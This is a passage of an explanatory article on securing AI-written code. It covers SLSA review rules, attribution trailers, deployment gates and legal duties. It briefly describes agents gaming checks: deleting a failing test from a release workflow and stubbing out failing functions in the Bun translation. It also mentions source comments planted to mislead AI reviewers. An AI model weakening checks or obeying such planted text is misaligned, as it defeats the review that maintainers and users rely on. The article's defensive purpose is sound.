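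Level 4 closes several loopholes in ordinary review. The reviewers must approve the final version, so an author can't add code after approval. The system must also show them clearly what the change would do. An approval for one branch doesn't carry over to another, except in well-understood cases such as preparing a release.

Like many volunteer projects, the date library has only one maintainer, so it can reach Level 3 but not Level 4. Even at Level 4, SLSA says only that reviews should cover at least security-relevant properties. No record can show how carefully someone read the code, and two tired reviewers can still approve the path traversal flaw.

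### When agents write and review the code

SLSA defines a "trusted person" as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes, so an agent can't supply either of the two approvals at Level 4. If an agent submits a change under its own account, two people have to review it. If the maintainer submits the same change, the maintainer counts as one of the two, and only one more person has to approve it.

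This gives teams a reason to let agents work under a developer's account, which is worse because the record then names the developer as the author of code they may never have read. It seems better to give each agent its own account and count only the people who reviewed the final version.

SLSA also recognises "trusted robots", automated tools that an organisation may permanently exempt from review. Its examples are programs that copy code between repositories, and Dependabot, which proposes updates to dependencies. A tool qualifies only if no single person can influence its identity or code. A coding agent could meet this condition as worded but defeat its purpose, because the person who writes the prompt, or a stranger whose text the agent reads, can change what the agent does without touching its code. The definition doesn't mention prompts or model weights. A team that wants to keep the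 protection of Level 4 shouldn't exempt general-purpose agents.

Suppose a team nevertheless has one agent write the code and others review it. If a reviewing agent misses a flaw with probability m = 0.301, the rate from Sun and colleagues' test of self-review, then two reviewers whose mistakes are independent both miss it with probability

m² = 0.301² ≈ 0.09

If both reviewers use the same model and always miss the same flaws, the second one adds nothing and the probability stays at 0.30. For two copies of one model, the actual figure is probably somewhere in between. Reviewers based on different models, with different instructions and no access to the author's reasoning, should do better, but they may still miss some of the same flaws if they learned from similar code.

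Independence matters even more against an attacker. A comment in the source could contain instructions aimed at the reviewing agents, and the same comment might mislead them all. A dishonest employee who controls the prompts of both the AI author and the AI reviewer can also make a change alone, which two-party review should prevent. AI review is a useful extra filter before a person looks at the code, but it shouldn't count as one of the two parties.

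### Recording that a model wrote the code

A team can apply stricter review to AI-written code only if it knows which code that is. The simplest way to record this is a commit trailer, a line at the end of the commit message.

Linux kernel contributors have long used a Signed-off-by trailer to certify that they have the right to submit their code. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding this trailer because only a human can legally certify this. The person who submits the change must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. An assistant that finds a bug must build and test its fix, state what it couldn't test, and leave the fix for a person to send.

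The document appeared with Linux 7.0 in 2026 and also asked for an Assisted-by trailer, which at first had to name the agent and the exact model version. In July, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* circulated a proposal by the developer Christian Brauner to shorten it to "Assisted-by: LLM". Brauner argued that model names gave companies free advertising and added little useful information. He has a point for everyday review, but the model's name would help if a model was later found to have a particular weakness. Another developer suggested adding what the model had done, such as design, code or tests, which would probably help reviewers more than either version.

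The kernel's attribution rule may not last. According to Corbet, at least one maintainer was removing the trailers before accepting changes. A separate July proposal, *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, would delete the rule. One copy of the kernel's guidance contains the short trailer, but the version on the kernel's documentation site has no attribution section between the sign-off rules and the procedure for fixing bugs. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the developer who promised to write the policy did not commit to enforcing it.

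More detailed formats record the origin of individual lines. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification, describes a file listing which lines came from a person, an AI model or both. For the date library, an entry might record that a given model wrote lines 42 to 67 of the loader and link to the conversation. Line numbers refer to one revision, so a later reader has to find the revision that last changed a line and then look up that revision's record. An optional hash lets tools recognise the lines if someone moves them.

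The draft has no field for a signature and doesn't specify where to store the records. Its examples use murmur3, a fast hash that offers no protection against deliberate forgery. Anyone who can edit the file can therefore change the stated author. Birkholz and Heldt (2026) have drafted a format for verifiable records that combines authorship with the messages and tool calls from the agent's session. This could give a reviewer much more context, but these sessions may contain passwords or company secrets, so many projects couldn't publish them.

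Most of these records are self-declared because the source control system receives only the finished text, which doesn't show whether a person typed a function, accepted a suggestion or pasted it from a chatbot. Developers can forget a trailer, and they have a reason to leave it out if labelled changes draw more suspicion. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests by the end of its study period, but the true share could be much higher.

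A hosted agent could produce stronger evidence of where a change came from. If the service runs the agent under its own account and signs each change, the source control system can verify that the change came from that service. But a missing signature wouldn't show that a person wrote the code, so a project shouldn't have weaker rules for code labeled as human-written. Applying the same security review to all risky changes avoids relying on the label.

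### A gate before deployment

Review protects users only if nobody can deploy unreviewed code. A deployment gate is a program that checks an artifact's records against a written policy and blocks the artifact from starting or being published if they don't comply. The check follows fixed rules, so it doesn't require trusting the agent or evaluating its code.

Suppose the booking website's owner wants a new version of the site to run only after review, an approved build and successful tests. For an artifact a built from commit c, the rule is:

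admit(a) = built(a, c) and reviewed(c) and tested(c)

The same commit has to appear in all three records. Otherwise, someone could combine a review of yesterday's harmless version with a correct record of today's build. The gate also has to check who signed each record and treat a missing record as a failure.

| Record | Who should sign it | What the policy requires |
|---|---|---|
| Build provenance | The build platform | The artifact's digest, an accepted builder, the official repository and commit c |
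| Review | The source control system | Two people approved the final version of commit c |
| Tests | The test service | Every required test ran on commit c and passed |

Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a large system of this kind as it stood in May 2024. Borg is the software that runs Google's services on its machines. A new version of a service goes through these steps:

1. At least one engineer other than the author approves the change, which then enters the central source repository.
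2. An isolated build platform compiles it and signs provenance that lists the source, dependencies, settings and digests.
3. Someone asks Borg to run the result under the service's identity, which determines the data it can reach.
4. Borg's central controller asks Binary Authorization whether the program and its configuration meet the policy for that identity.
5. If they do, the controller issues a certificate that the program uses to identify itself to other services. If they don't, Borg doesn't start the program.

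The check applies even if the person making the request has permission to deploy. Attaching the policy to the service's identity also lets Google apply different rules to the same code. A test version with no access to sensitive data can run under looser rules than a version that reads customers' messages.

By default, Google requires a traceable source, a build from submitted code and a submitted configuration. It keeps the source for at least 18 months. The gate treats code in the repository as reviewed because submission normally requires approval. This works only as long as the repository enforces that approval. A company with many repositories under different rules would need a separate, signed review record. The default rules also don't cover test results, so the three-part rule above is stricter in that respect.

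In an emergency, developers can override the gate to run unreviewed code. They have to give a reason, and the system logs the code and alerts the service's owners and the central security team. A process that runs at least once a day looks for jobs that no longer meet their policy and notifies the owners, but it doesn't stop the jobs. Some services can also opt out with a good reason, and Google uses other controls for experimental machine-learning code that changes too quickly for review.

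Outside code leaves a bigger gap in review. Google checks that an imported change is appropriate, such as being the latest version, but it often lacks the same review controls over every change outside developers make. If the booking website followed this practice, it could import the date library with its path traversal flaw and still satisfy every rule about its own code.

Google found the system easier to adopt because most of its teams already shared one repository, one review process and one build system. Smaller organisations can buy parts of it, such as Google Cloud's Binary Authorization service, which can use provenance from Google Cloud's build platform. Agreeing on the rules and finding every route that bypasses them is harder. Google recommends introducing the requirements one at a time. It gives no figures for how many bad deployments its gate has stopped.

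### Keeping agents out of the release pipeline

An agent that can edit the gate's rules can approve its own work, even without malicious intent. For example, an agent asked to get a release out may find that one test fails and delete the line that runs it from the workflow file. The build then succeeds, and the platform signs a correct record of a workflow that no longer runs the test.

Some agents took a similar shortcut during the translation of Bun, replacing failing functions with empty ones to make the code compile. A reviewer can notice this in ordinary code if the checks stay in place. If an agent weakens the checks themselves, later mistakes by any agent or person may also get through.

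Google treats every change to a deployment policy as a code change that needs review, and restricts the systems that enforce the policy more tightly still. The date library's maintainer could apply the same principle with a few permissions:

- The agent's account can propose changes, but it can't approve or merge them, create release labels or alter branch protection.
- The build platform reads the release workflow and policy from a protected branch, never from the change under examination.
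- A change to either file needs a named person's approval, even if the rest of the change qualifies for automatic merging.
- The job that compiles and tests the agent's code has no access to the signing identity or the registry. A separate job signs and publishes the result.
- Only a person can use the emergency override, with a credential that the agent's machine doesn't hold.

The files a workflow depends on need protection as well as the workflow file itself. The workflow may call a build script, which reads a configuration file containing a list of tests to ignore. An edit to any of these has the same effect as an edit to the workflow. In the TanStack compromise, attackers used the project's publishing identity without changing its workflow, so the signing set-up also needs its own protection.

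Tests are harder to protect because a useful agent has to write and update them, so the maintainer can't make them all read-only. One compromise is to keep a small set of acceptance tests in a repository that the agent can't change, and run them on the finished package. These could include a check that the loader refuses any file outside its folder. The agent can still edit the ordinary tests, and the review page can highlight any that it deletes or weakens.

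This separation slows some work. An agent can't repair a broken release workflow until someone is available to approve the fix, even when the fix is obvious. But release workflows change much less often than ordinary code, so all but the busiest teams should have time to read every change to them.

### Legal requirements

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, has the broadest requirements, covering most software and connected devices sold in the EU. It came into force on 10 December 2024. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. They must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

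The main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must then design products to be secure, release them without known exploitable vulnerabilities, test and review their security regularly, and provide updates throughout a support period that is normally at least five years. They must also keep a software bill of materials that covers at least direct dependencies, and take due care when they include third-party components.

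These duties are the same whether a person or a model wrote the code. The Act doesn't require reproducible builds, SLSA provenance or a label for AI-written code, although such records could help a manufacturer show that it took care. The Act generally doesn't cover a volunteer who gives the date library away without any commercial activity. The company that sells booking software containing the library is responsible for the path traversal flaw in its product, so it has a legal reason to ask how the library's maintainer reviews changes.

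In the United States, the main reference is the Secure Software Development Framework from NIST, the national standards institute. Version 1.1, from February 2022, recommends practices such as protecting code from unauthorised changes, reviewing or analysing it for vulnerabilities, and keeping provenance data for each release. NIST published a draft of version 1.2 in December 2025. A companion document from July 2024, on developing AI models, does not distinguish between human-written and AI-generated source code, because NIST assumes that developers will check all code for vulnerabilities before using it. The framework is voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires it.

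For several years, federal purchasing rules required software suppliers to state that they followed NIST's secure software development practices. An executive order of May 2021 led to a White House budget office memo in September 2022 that told agencies to obtain these statements, and the standard form appeared in March 2024. In January 2025, another order called for suppliers to submit supporting evidence that the government could check by machine, but a new administration removed that requirement in June 2025.

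The budget office withdrew the 2022 memo in January 2026. Its replacement, memo M-26-05, lets each agency set requirements based on its own risk assessment. Agencies may still ask for the standard form or a software bill of materials, but are no longer required to. A company that sells the booking software to several agencies may therefore have to meet different requirements for each, and needs to check each contract.
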